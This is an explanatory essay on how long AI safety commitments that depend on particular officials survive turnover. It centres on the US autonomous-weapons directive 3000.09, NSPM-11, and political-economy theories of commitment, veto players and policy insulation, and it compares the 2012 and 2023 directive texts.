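# How durable are AI safety commitments that depend on particular officials or leaders

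## What it means for a safety commitment to depend on a leader

An AI safety commitment is a stated limit that a government, armed force or company places on what it will do with artificial intelligence, such as a promise to test a weapon before fielding it. Some commitments are written into law, and only a legislature can change them. Many others depend only on the signature of one official or executive, and the next person in that office can withdraw them without anyone else's approval.

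Kathleen Hicks, the US deputy secretary of defense from 2021 to 2025, dealt with both policies that the department's leaders could change themselves and rules that only Congress could change. On 25 January 2023 she approved the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, which sets US policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own. Her approval also cancelled the 2012 version, and nobody outside the department had to agree. She had less freedom in 2021, when she signed a memo creating a chief digital and AI officer. She could put the new officer in charge of the department's AI work, but the chief data officer had to keep reporting through the chief information officer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, a National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly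 US defense policy law, required this, so changing it would have taken an act of Congress. The AI officer's own place in the hierarchy had no such legal protection, and in August 2025 the department's new leaders moved the office under an under secretary.

### Formal and working survival

Turnover is the replacement of the person or group with authority over a commitment. A commitment is leader-dependent if one official or executive can end it, or let it lapse, without anyone else's consent. A veto holder is a person or body whose consent is required. Congress is a veto holder for the data officer's reporting line, but the directive has no veto holder outside the department's top leadership.

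A commitment survives formally as long as its text is in force, but it survives in practice only if people still carry out its duties, with staff, money and consequences for failure. These two kinds of survival need to be measured separately because repeal leaves a public record and invites debate, while neglect usually does neither.

The department's policy on "Responsible AI" is one example. The directive requires officials to keep AI in weapons consistent with a 2022 plan for carrying out that policy, and the plan is still formally in effect. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, credits the department's AI office with supporting the policy since 2022 but also describes problems with collaboration and staffing. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with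 department’s ambitions*, reported that the responsible-AI office had filled three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), an account of the audit by the small site Bureaucracy Times, adds that 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were incomplete in April 2026. The department had aimed to finish 76 percent of the plan's lines of effort by the end of fiscal year 2025. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports that officials acknowledge that AI weapons and projects do not always follow the guidelines closely.

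A change of leaders does not explain all of this. The council that coordinates the policy stopped meeting in late 2024, before the new administration took office, and did not resume until August 2025. Officials attributed the gap to other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the audit. Working survival can fail under the same leaders who made the commitment. It is also hard to measure. Bureaucracy Times notes that the AI office counted finished tasks but had no metric for the implementation of Responsible AI itself.

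### The instruments

The table sets out the main forms that a commitment can take. The entries describe the usual US arrangement, and particular cases differ.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can end it | By what procedure | How outsiders would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech or pledge | Any leader | That leader or a successor | None; silence is enough | By comparing later conduct with the words |
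| Memo | A secretary or deputy secretary | Whoever holds either office | A new memo | Often they would not, unless someone releases or leaks it |
| Department directive | A secretary or deputy secretary | Whoever holds either office; sometimes a lower official, if nobody objects | Internal comment, legal review, approval | The text on a public website changes or disappears |
| Presidential order or memorandum | The president | Any later president | A new order | Publication, except for classified parts |
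| Statute | Congress and the president | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers over a veto | A bill and recorded votes | The bill is public from the start |
| Funding line | Congress, usually for a year | Congress; officials can also leave posts empty | Non-renewal, or slow hiring | Budget documents and audits |
| Review body | Congress, a department head or a company board | Its creator; its chair can simply stop calling meetings | Repeal of its charter, or inactivity | Missing reports, audits, complaints from members |
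| Contract | An agency and a supplier | The agency, for default or convenience; the supplier as the terms allow | Notice of termination | Company statements, lawsuits, procurement records |
| Company charter | Founders, directors and shareholders | Usually directors and shareholders together | Board resolution, shareholder vote, public filing | The amended filing |
| Habit and training | Instructors, commanders, long-serving staff | Nobody at a stroke; it fades as people leave or courses change | None | Surveys, accident inquiries, former staff |

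Presidential documents are easier to end than their formality suggests. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in national security. One sentence in it rescinds and replaces the previous president's memorandum on the subject, along with the agency guidance issued under it. Under a standard closing clause, the new memorandum creates no right enforceable in court, so citizens and companies have no legal remedy under it if the government ignores it.

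Contracts may be less durable than they look, even though two parties sign them. NSPM-11 also tells agencies to terminate, as far as the law permits, contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. One of those policies is that no supplier may be able to disable or block an AI system on which US forces depend. A supplier that cut off a military customer to enforce its own safety limits would be acting against that policy.

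Commitments written into statute also depend on officials. Congress can require a review and pay for the reviewers, but officials still have to hire them and read what they write. A statute is therefore much better at keeping a commitment in law than at ensuring that it is carried out.

### How a defense directive comes into force and ends

The Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since 2025, sets out how it makes its own rules in *DoW Issuances Program* (2026). The current edition took effect on 20 January 2026. It reserves directives for subjects that need direct oversight by the secretary or deputy secretary, and only those two can approve a directive, except for some organizational charters.

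Staff in the office responsible for the subject write the draft directive. For autonomous weapons, that is the office of the under secretary for policy. After an editorial check, every part of the department with duties under the directive has 30 workdays to agree or object. The inspector general and the director of administration must always receive a copy. Lawyers then review the text, the secretary or deputy signs it, and the department publishes it. The timetable allows 160 workdays, or about seven and a half months, for a new or reissued directive, not counting the drafting. It allows 98 workdays for a substantive amendment and 51 for a cancellation.

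Objections slow this process but don't stop it. The owning office must try to settle them, but if it can't, it may go ahead as long as it explains both sides to the person who will sign. The lawyers have more power, because any text they find legally insufficient has to go back for rework. But they review whether the text is lawful, and the department can usually drop a limit it set for itself without breaking the law.

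If no one objects, an official as junior as the owning office's chief of staff may approve a cancellation. If an organization objects, the lawyers must confirm that the cancellation is sound, and an official of at least the original signer's rank must approve it. A worried colonel or assistant secretary who can get their organization to object can therefore send the decision up to the deputy secretary. At that level, only the secretary or the president can block the cancellation.

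The rulebook also requires a yearly political check. The owning office must verify that each policy is "consistent with law and the policies of the current administration", meaning the president, the secretary, the deputy and the senior official in charge of the subject. This has a good democratic reason, since voters elect presidents partly to change policy. But it also means that offices routinely check directives against the new leadership's policies, even when no scandal or failure has prompted a review. The Department of Defense's 2012 rules relied more on age. Officials reviewed each issuance before its fifth anniversary, and new ones expired after ten years. The 2026 edition keeps ten years as a target for updating, but only temporary memoranda now have an expiry date.

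NSPM-11 gave the secretary 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. That period contained about 62 workdays, far fewer than the standard timetable, although the rules allow a faster one when the president asks. No news of a finished update had appeared by early December. The rules also now limit a directive to 12 pages and bar it from containing procedures, while the 2023 text fills 24 pages and includes detailed steps for reviewing weapons. Unless the department grants itself a waiver, a full reissue would have to drop those steps or move them into a lower-ranking instruction, which an under secretary can approve alone.

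The secretary and deputy can also bypass the whole process by setting policy in a memo. The department posts its unclassified policy memos behind a staff login. A memo could suspend part of the directive without changing the public text.

### What the directive limits

The Department of Defense counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons with a supervisor who can stop an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. The distinction depends on who selects the target and has little to do with how modern the software is. The Israeli Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, is arguably autonomous under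 this definition because it circles an area until it detects enemy radar and then attacks the source.

Under the directive, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must review and approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Several categories are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

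Many people, some of them senior officers, believe that US policy goes further and requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives two examples. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for counter-drone weapons, told reporters that existing policy did not authorize the military to take the human out of the loop. Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that a human must decide before any lethal attack on a person, and described this as a line he drew within current policy. Allen wrote that the 2012 text contained no such requirement, and the 2023 text does not contain one either.

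It does require a design that leaves room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" by commanders and operators. A commander might exercise that judgment well before an attack, by deciding where a weapon may operate and for how long. The phrase has no agreed definition. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, cites a 2016 statement in which US diplomats said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level varies with the operating environment. That is a reasonable argument for a rule that has to cover both missile defense and armed drones, but the vagueness also lets new leaders decide that a lower level is appropriate without changing the rule's wording.

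Where a human does approve each attack, the manufacturer or the military may have chosen to require it. Anduril, a US defense company, markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision. An operator still makes the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive that Just Security cites. This kind of restraint depends more on leaders than the directive does, because a change in operating procedure could remove it.

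### How often the leaders change

The US has had seven confirmed secretaries of defense since the department issued the directive in November 2012: Leon Panetta, Chuck Hagel, Ash Carter, Jim Mattis, Mark Esper, Lloyd Austin and Pete Hegseth. Hegseth still held the post on 2 December 2026, when Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on plans for a new command he had proposed two months earlier. There were six handovers in those 14 years, an average of one every two years and four months. Another five people served only as acting secretary, some for just days. Even these short stints matter because the department lets acting officials approve issuances.

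The deputy's office has turned over nearly as often. Its confirmed holders over the period were Carter, Robert Work, Patrick Shanahan, David Norquist, Hicks and Stephen Feinberg, who took office in March 2025. The 2012 text of the directive stayed in force for just over ten years, under six of the seven secretaries.

Chief executives of large companies tend to last about twice as long as defense secretaries. Equilar, which collects data on executives, put the median tenure of S&P 500 chief executives at 4.8 years in 2022, down from six years in 2013. Those figures include people still in the job, so completed tenures run longer.

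## Theories of why successors keep or drop a commitment

A new leader who can end a predecessor's commitment does not always do so. Economists and political scientists have offered four main explanations, based on the leader's incentives when the time comes to act, the number of people who must consent to a change, the protections that earlier leaders built in, and the people who have come to rely on the commitment or believe in it.

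### Promises that look worse later

A policymaker can have good reason to break a promise even if nobody's goals have changed. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate this with a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams or levees. But people know that once houses exist, protecting them will be the government's best option, so they build anyway and the government pays for the protection.

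Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what has already happened and given that later policymakers will choose in the same way. Take a case with two periods. Let π₂ be policy in the second period, x₁ and x₂ the choices that people make in each period, X₁ and X₂ the functions that describe how those choices respond to policy, and S the social goal. A policymaker who waits until the second period chooses π₂ so that

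∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A planner who could commit in advance would add another term to the left side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁)

The extra term captures how expectations about later policy affect what people do in the first period. By the second period those choices have already been made, so the policymaker ignores this effect. The two plans coincide only if the extra term is zero, either because early choices do not respond to expected policy or because they do not affect the goal.

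Weapons testing could have the same problem. A company that expects the Pentagon to waive a review in an emergency has less reason to pay for the test data required for that review. When a war comes, officials have a finished weapon, little data on it and commanders who want to use it, so a waiver may be their best remaining option. Kydland and Prescott stress that policymakers in this position need not be "stupid or evil".

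The problem can arise without turnover, but turnover probably makes it worse, because a successor did not make the promise and loses less face by breaking it. Kydland and Prescott also note that a change of administration affects expectations immediately, so a commitment can lose some of its value before the new leader changes anything.

In a 1991 essay on government commitment, the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle distinguished two reasons to believe a promise. A commitment has motivational credibility if the leader will still want to keep it when the time comes, and imperative credibility if the leader will have no choice. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, make a similar distinction and argue that rulers have very rarely stayed trustworthy through good behavior alone.

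North and Weingast draw their evidence from the English Crown's debts. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest, then refused to return the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. They did not get their money back until 1628, under his son Charles I. A ruler who expects to borrow again has a reason to repay, but this reason weakens when the regime's survival is at stake, because the future then counts for less. North and Weingast point to a long history of rulers breaking agreements under the strain of major wars. If the same is true of military AI commitments, those that rest on a leader's goodwill are most likely to fail in wartime, when they matter most.

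After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. A war with France explains why the government wanted so much money, but not why lenders supplied it. Earlier kings had also been desperate for money and had resorted to forced loans. The settlement also suited the new king, because Parliament gave him enough tax revenue to fight the war. The fate of two earlier kings made the threat of removal believable.

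### How many people must agree

Parliament's power to refuse the Crown its consent makes it what Tsebelis (1995) calls a "veto player", a person or body that can block a change in policy. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, he compares political systems by their veto players. He assumes that each has a preferred policy and accepts a change only if it brings policy closer to that preference. The set of changes that all of them would accept is the "winset", and the smaller it is, the more stable the policy.

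It follows that adding a veto holder, or moving veto holders further apart along the same line, never makes the winset larger. It also follows that when a veto holder is a group that decides by majority, disagreement inside the group tends to leave more room for change.

If one person decides policy, it moves to whatever that person prefers and moves again when a successor takes over. When several people can each veto a change, replacing one of them may not affect policy. In one of Tsebelis's examples, three people must all agree. One of them changes position, but policy stays the same because no alternative suits all three. Change becomes possible when someone whose views are closer to those of the other two replaces that person. So a new leader matters most when the previous one was the only person still blocking a change.

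Counting the offices that could veto a change can exaggerate how well a rule is protected. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, shows that a veto holder adds no stability if its views fall within the range of the others' views. When President François Mitterrand of France faced a right-wing majority in parliament, he refused to sign its decrees, and the majority had to pass the measures as ordinary laws. A president from the same side would have signed. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president are three veto holders, but their views are much closer when one party controls all three. The secretary and deputy secretary of defense serve the same president, so for most purposes the autonomy directive has one veto holder.

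This theory is about whether a leader can change a rule. It doesn't predict that the leader will, and many leaders have other priorities.

### Protections built in by the previous side

Some successors want to undo what they inherit. Alexander Hamilton warned in the Federalist Papers that a successor often sees reversing a predecessor's work as "the best proof he can give of his capacity and desert". *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) quotes this passage and traces how later scholars developed the idea.

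The most influential of these theorists is the political scientist Terry Moe. In *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), he argues that public agencies are often imposed by the winners of a political contest rather than agreed to for everyone's benefit. The losers cannot walk away as they could from a bad business deal. But the winners do not own the agency, and opponents who later take office gain the legal right to redirect or destroy it.

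Groups that expect to lose power try to protect their work before they do. As de Figueiredo summarizes Moe's argument, they write detailed laws, staff agencies with professionals who guard their own autonomy, limit political oversight, place the agency in a friendly part of the government and give courts a larger role. These protections also reduce the creators' own control and can make an agency clumsy. They work best where laws are hard to pass, because laws there are also hard to repeal. In a parliamentary system, where one party may control both the government and the legislature, the next majority can easily remove them.

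McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987), writing about how politicians keep control of officials, argued that legislators can narrow an agency's choices in advance by setting its procedures. Moe argued that the same procedures restrict later politicians too. For example, a law requiring an independent test report before the military fields a weapon would constrain a future secretary as well as the program's managers.

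In his 1989 chapter *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, Moe argues that opponents of an insulated agency keep looking for chances to impose structures that hamper it, and its supporters have to keep defending it. The theory therefore predicts that insulated commitments will last longer than others but will still face attack after a change of power. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* addresses how durable such agencies are.

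De Figueiredo asks how the odds of returning to power affect these choices. He models two groups that alternate in office unpredictably over an indefinite period, each able to dismantle the other's programs or leave them alone. He finds that uncertainty about who will win makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, contrary to what the earlier literature suggested. A president might leave a rival's testing rule in place, hoping that the rival's party will later spare one of his own. When one side nearly always wins, only the weaker side protects its programs from being dismantled, because it rarely gets the chance to create any and cannot count on the stronger side to leave them alone.

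### Rules that gain supporters

A rule can also become harder to remove as people adapt to it. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in a 2000 article on path dependence that people invest in existing arrangements, learn how to use them and coordinate with others who do the same. Those arrangements then become harder to reverse over time, even if nobody would choose them from scratch.

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) applies similar reasoning to what happens to American reforms after they pass. Airline deregulation lasted because companies reorganized themselves around the new market. The 1986 tax reform removed many special tax breaks but created few groups with a strong interest in keeping them out, and Congress later restored many of them. On this view, a weapons-testing rule is more likely to last if it produces test ranges, specialist careers and companies that sell testing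 services. The Pentagon's understaffed responsible-AI office has few people to defend it.

The process can just as easily strengthen a commitment's opponents. Companies that build their business around fielding weapons quickly will also hire staff, make investments and lobby to protect them.

Beliefs, like interests, can lead successors to keep a commitment. In a 1998 article on international norms, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a three-stage life cycle. Advocates first persuade others to accept a norm, then adoption spreads quickly, and finally people internalize the norm and stop debating it. Professional training helps people internalize norms. If officers have learned to regard an untested weapon as unfit for use, they may keep testing even after a new secretary drops the testing rule. Experiments have examined how well norms last after the people who hold them leave.

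The timing of departures may matter as well as their number. In the model in *Commitment, Deference, and Legislative Institutions* (1995), a legislature can sustain its norms even though every member eventually leaves, because generations of members overlap. By extension, an office that loses its staff gradually should keep its habits better than one that loses everyone at once. Political appointees in Washington mostly leave together when the presidency changes parties, while the tenures of military officers and career civil servants overlap.

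### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much these mechanisms could matter. If each new leader repeals a rule with probability 0.3, the rule survives one turnover with probability 0.7 and four turnovers with probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24.

Now suppose that repeal needs the agreement of three veto holders, each of whom independently favors it with probability 0.3. The chance of repeal at each turnover falls to 0.3³, or 0.027, and the chance of surviving four turnovers rises to about 0.90. But if the three always agree, the chance of survival falls back to 0.24, as if one person decided. Real governments are usually between these two cases. If one party controls all three positions at two of the four turnovers, and the holders are independent at the other two, the chance of survival is about 0.46.

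These figures cover only repeal of the text. *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* (Muthoo and Shepsle, 2017) points out that people also break and reinterpret rules. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance at each turnover that officials stop carrying out the duty, and that nobody later revives it. Veto holders can't block this, because officials don't need consent to do nothing. The chance that the duty never lapses over four turnovers is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Multiplying this by the chance that the text survives gives the chance that the commitment is both still on the books and still carried out.

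| Who must agree to repeal the rule | Formal survival after four turnovers | Working survival after four turnovers |
|---|---|---|
| One leader | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Three veto holders who always agree | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Three veto holders, under one party at two of the turnovers | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Three independent veto holders | 0.90 | 0.37 |

In the last case, adding a fourth independent veto holder would raise the chance that the rule survives and still works only from 0.37 to 0.40, while halving the chance of a lapse would raise it to 0.59. Once a rule is reasonably well protected against repeal, funding staff and inspections may therefore do more to keep it working than adding another veto holder.

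The calculation assumes that the risk is the same at every turnover. Pierson's theory would imply that it falls as a rule gains supporters, and North and Weingast's that it jumps during a war. A risk of 0.3 may also be too high for some rules. A version of the US autonomy directive has stayed in force through six changes of confirmed defense secretary, which would happen only about 12 percent of the time if each new secretary had a 0.3 chance of repealing it. But a single case cannot establish the true rate.

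### Should leaders bind their successors?

A rule can survive without being good. Tsebelis takes no general position on whether stability is desirable, because people's views on it depend on whether they like current policy.

One democratic objection to binding successors is that it lets the losers of an election keep governing through the rules they left behind. *Rules, Discretion, and Accountability in Macroeconomic Policymaking* (Keech 1992) connects the economists' case for rules to questions of delegation and accountability in representative government. Voters can't fairly hold leaders responsible for the results of a rule those leaders had no power to change. The objection is weaker against a statute, because an elected legislature passed it and a later one can repeal it. A deputy secretary has a much weaker claim to bind an elected president's team.

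The other objection is that a fixed rule can make AI less safe, because no rule anticipates every situation and AI changes quickly. A testing standard designed for software that stays the same after fielding may not suit a system updated every week. Officials could then approve dangerous weapons because they meet the old standard, or reject safer ones because they do not. Brookings (2016) warns of this kind of over-commitment, in which a government ties policy too tightly to one goal. It ranks commitment devices by strength, from independent institutions such as central banks, through public targets, to formal published advice.

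Halac and Yared (2014) study the trade-off between commitment and flexibility in government budgets. In their model, the government is too eager to spend now, but it also has private information about economic shocks. A strict rule curbs this bias but keeps the government from acting on what it knows, so some discretion may be best. Defense officials are in a similar position because they may know from classified intelligence that a threat is urgent, and outsiders cannot easily tell a real emergency from impatience.

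Supporters of binding rules can answer these objections by making the rules easier to revise. A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the people in charge renew it. This gives each generation a say, but it also lets any single veto holder end the rule by refusing to renew it. If the rule expires at every turnover, the three independent veto holders from the calculation, each with a 0.7 chance of favoring it, renew it with probability 0.7³, or about 0.34. It then survives four turnovers only about 1 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent when repeal needed their consent.

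Scheduled review is gentler, because the old rule stays in force until someone changes it. Officials have to consider whether the rule still fits the technology, and neglect becomes easier to spot. But reviews also give a hostile leader a regular chance to weaken the rule. Their effect depends largely on who conducts them and whether the reviewers publish their reasons. NSPM-11 ordered yearly reviews of the autonomy directive but assigned them to the department that the directive is supposed to restrain.

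A third approach is to fix the procedure and leave the outcome open. A law could require independent tests, a written explanation for any waiver and notice to Congress, without stating which weapons the military may field. New leaders could still change policy, but they would have to do it openly and with evidence in front of them. Kydland and Prescott similarly recommend simple rules because everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. Procedural requirements are not neutral, as McCubbins, Noll and Weingast would point out, since they make some outcomes easier to reach than others. They can also become paperwork that nobody reads.

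They also suggest making rules slow to change, for example by having Congress legislate monetary and fiscal policy rules that take effect only after two years. US defense secretaries have served only slightly longer than that on average since 2012, so under a similar delay, a secretary who loosened the autonomy directive would often leave office before the change took effect. This would remove much of the temptation to loosen it for a current project.

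Kydland and Prescott would allow faster changes in emergencies, but North and Weingast found that this is when rulers tend to break their word. The English settlement dealt with this by letting the Crown act in a crisis only if Parliament agreed. An equivalent for autonomous weapons would let the deputy secretary waive a review only with the consent of someone outside the department who has the security clearance and staff to answer within hours.

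## Comparing the texts of the US autonomy directive, 2012 to 2026

The US autonomy directive has no outside check of this kind, yet its core has stayed the same through three changes of president. Comparing its versions shows which parts later officials kept or relaxed, and gives some evidence about why it lasted.

The department has published three versions of the directive. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, signed the first on 21 November 2012. On 8 May 2017 the department issued Change 1, a lightly edited version that kept Carter's name at the bottom. Kathleen Hicks approved a full replacement in January 2023.

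### What the 2023 revision changed

Change 1 did not alter the rules for weapons, so the most important comparison is between the 2012 and 2023 texts. Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, annotated the 2023 text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

| Provision | November 2012 | January 2023 | Effect |
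|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Same words | Kept |
| Definition of an autonomous weapon | Selects and engages targets without further intervention by a human operator | Drops "human", but defines an operator as a person | Kept |
| Senior review | Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | Kept, with one reviewer a rank lower |
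| Autonomous weapons that use lethal force against people | Need senior review | Need senior review | Kept |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, geographic area and other conditions | Tightened |
| Modified weapons | No detailed rule | New review if changes go beyond the earlier approval | Tightened |
| AI | No specific rules | Must follow the department's AI ethical principles and its 2022 plan for responsible AI | Added |
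| Help with the review | None | A working group, a flowchart and a named office for requests | Added |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as expected | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do | Loosened |
| Supervised defenses exempt from review | Those protecting crewed bases and vehicles on the spot | Also networked defenses located elsewhere, and those protecting uncrewed vehicles | Loosened |
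| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles must not choose new targets alone | No equivalent rule | Loosened |
| Emergency waiver | The reviewers request it together; it cannot cover the legal review | Any one reviewer can request it; no exception for the legal review | Loosened |
| Retesting after later changes | Required for any change | "Appropriate" testing, as the test director decides | Loosened |
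| Expiry | After ten years, unless officials act within five; removed in 2017 | None in the text | Removed |

Many of the additions dealt with practical problems. Under the 2012 text, program managers had no clear place to ask whether a weapon needed senior review, and nothing in the purchasing process prompted them to ask. The new working group can now advise them. Acquisition officials must also document any decision that a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. The testing requirements now apply however the department buys a weapon, including through its faster purchasing routes.

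The revision also closed gaps in coverage. A weapon with an autonomous mode now needs review even if operators can also run it in a less autonomous one, unless another exemption covers it. An upgrade that makes a weapon autonomous after years of service can also trigger a review, according to Lawfare. Attacks must now stay within a geographic area as well as a time limit, so Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and place. But the directive sets no maximum area or duration, and requires only that the limits match what commanders and operators intend.

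The exemptions for defensive weapons, by contrast, became broader. In 2012 they covered supervised systems that protected the crewed base or vehicle they were on, so someone nearby could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. Under the 2023 text, Scharre notes, the department can put a supervised system such as the Navy's Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval. The supervisor may then depend on a data link that an enemy can jam. Weapons protecting crewed vehicles must also be for local defense against sudden or overwhelming attacks to qualify, but the exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles has no such condition.

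The Department of Defense's 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from starting to choose their own targets when communications failed. The directive no longer contains that rule. The practical difference may be small, because under either text officials could approve a drone designed to continue alone after losing contact, as long as it went through senior review. But the old rule gave designers a plain instruction about what should happen when communications failed.

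Waivers became easier to seek. Scharre points out that changing "and" to "or" in the list of officials lets one of them, in theory, ask the deputy secretary for a waiver even if the others disagree. Although the exception for legal review is missing, a separate paragraph of the Department of Defense's 2023 text still requires the armed services to review the legality of every such weapon. A waiver would remove the senior officials' duty to verify that the services had done so.

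### The wording that critics disputed

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, criticized several of the new definitions in a 2023 review with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. An unnamed defense official had explained some of the changes at a briefing for civil society groups that January.

One dispute is over "unintended engagement", which the directive aims to prevent. The 2012 text defined it as force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target. The 2023 text changed this to force "against" such people or objects. Human Rights Watch worries that the new definition covers a weapon that attacks civilians but not one that harms them indirectly, for example by damaging infrastructure they rely on. The official replied that the department had meant to broaden the term. The criticism seems overstated,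 because both definitions also include unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

The department also removed several references to "control". The 2012 text warned of "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", while the new text mostly refers to interference by those parties. The official said the word was less accurate and had raised questions about how it differed from judgment. These passages were about hackers and enemy forces, so the edit barely changed the duties of American operators. Human Rights Watch considered the edit significant because US diplomats had repeatedly objected to the word in international talks, where many other countries want a requirement of "meaningful human control".

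The criticism of "sufficient confidence" is stronger. Human Rights Watch counts six uses of the phrase in the 2023 text and none in 2012, and Scharre also calls it a softer requirement. The department could reasonably answer that no test can ensure that a weapon will work in every battle. But someone has to decide how much confidence is sufficient, and that person may be more willing to take risks than their predecessor. A new glossary note has a similar effect, because it defines minimizing failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission.

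Human Rights Watch's larger complaint is that neither version prohibits any weapon. Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, likewise told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

### What happened after each change of president

When Donald Trump first took office in January 2017, the department had until that November to reissue the directive, cancel it or certify it as current. Otherwise, it would expire in November 2022. Leaders who disliked the policy could have let it lapse without announcing a decision.

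Change 1 removed the expiry clause less than four months into the new administration. The Department of Defense described the edits as administrative updates to titles and references, and did not mention the clause. Robert Work, whom President Obama had appointed, was still deputy secretary. Nothing in the document shows whether any political appointee reconsidered the policy or whether staff handled the change as routine maintenance.

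The same administration added to these commitments in February 2020, when Secretary Mark Esper adopted five principles under which the department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A governable system is, among other things, one that people can switch off if it behaves in unintended ways.

Joe Biden's appointees did not revise the directive for more than a year after January 2021. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, joined the department in April 2022 and was its first director of emerging capabilities policy. According to DefenseScoop, he said that year that the revision had not been his decision. A department rule required officials to cancel, revise or reissue such documents every ten years. He planned to start the revision with the ethical principles and the new chief digital and AI office, neither of which had existed in 2012. The Biden team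 therefore wrote principles adopted by Trump's first administration into the directive.

The old version was originally due to expire on its tenth anniversary, and Hicks signed the new one 65 days after that date. If the expiry date had still applied, the United States would have had no autonomy directive in between.

The ten-year rule explains the timing of the revision better than the decision to make it. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, a public list of directives in force, had 46 entries numbered in the 3000s in August 2026, including the one on autonomy. Sixteen of them were more than ten years old when Hicks signed, and the department had not reissued them three years later. Most had received smaller amendments, but one on commercial space launches dated from 1986 and had last changed in 1988. Horowitz's superiors could probably have made another light edit or missed the deadline,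 but they chose to use the occasion to revise the policy.

The office of the under secretary for policy has been responsible for the directive throughout, but the people who shaped it have left. Scharre went to a think tank, and Horowitz returned to the University of Pennsylvania. The office also changed, and by January 2024 Horowitz had a new post that merged two previously separate offices, according to CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). The 2023 text names the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office as the recipient of requests for review, so a reorganization can leave program managers with outdated instructions on where to send them.

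Trump's second administration left the text unchanged for its first 16 months. Meanwhile, Pentagon officials continued to misread it as requiring a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

### The 2026 order

NSPM-11's 90-day deadline for updating the directive expired on 3 September 2026. The update is supposed to account for fast-changing AI capabilities, ensure that the AI systems the military adopts respect the chain of command, and fit the memorandum's general policy. Yearly reviews are to follow, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls the directive's first fixed revision cycle, although the 2012 text had a five-year deadline.

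The order does not specify whether the rules should become looser or stricter, and the secretary could cite the general policy in support of either. In that policy, the White House calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and controllable. The policy never mentions human judgment over the use of force. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so an autonomous weapon with a supervisor could meet the definition even if no one approved its individual targets.

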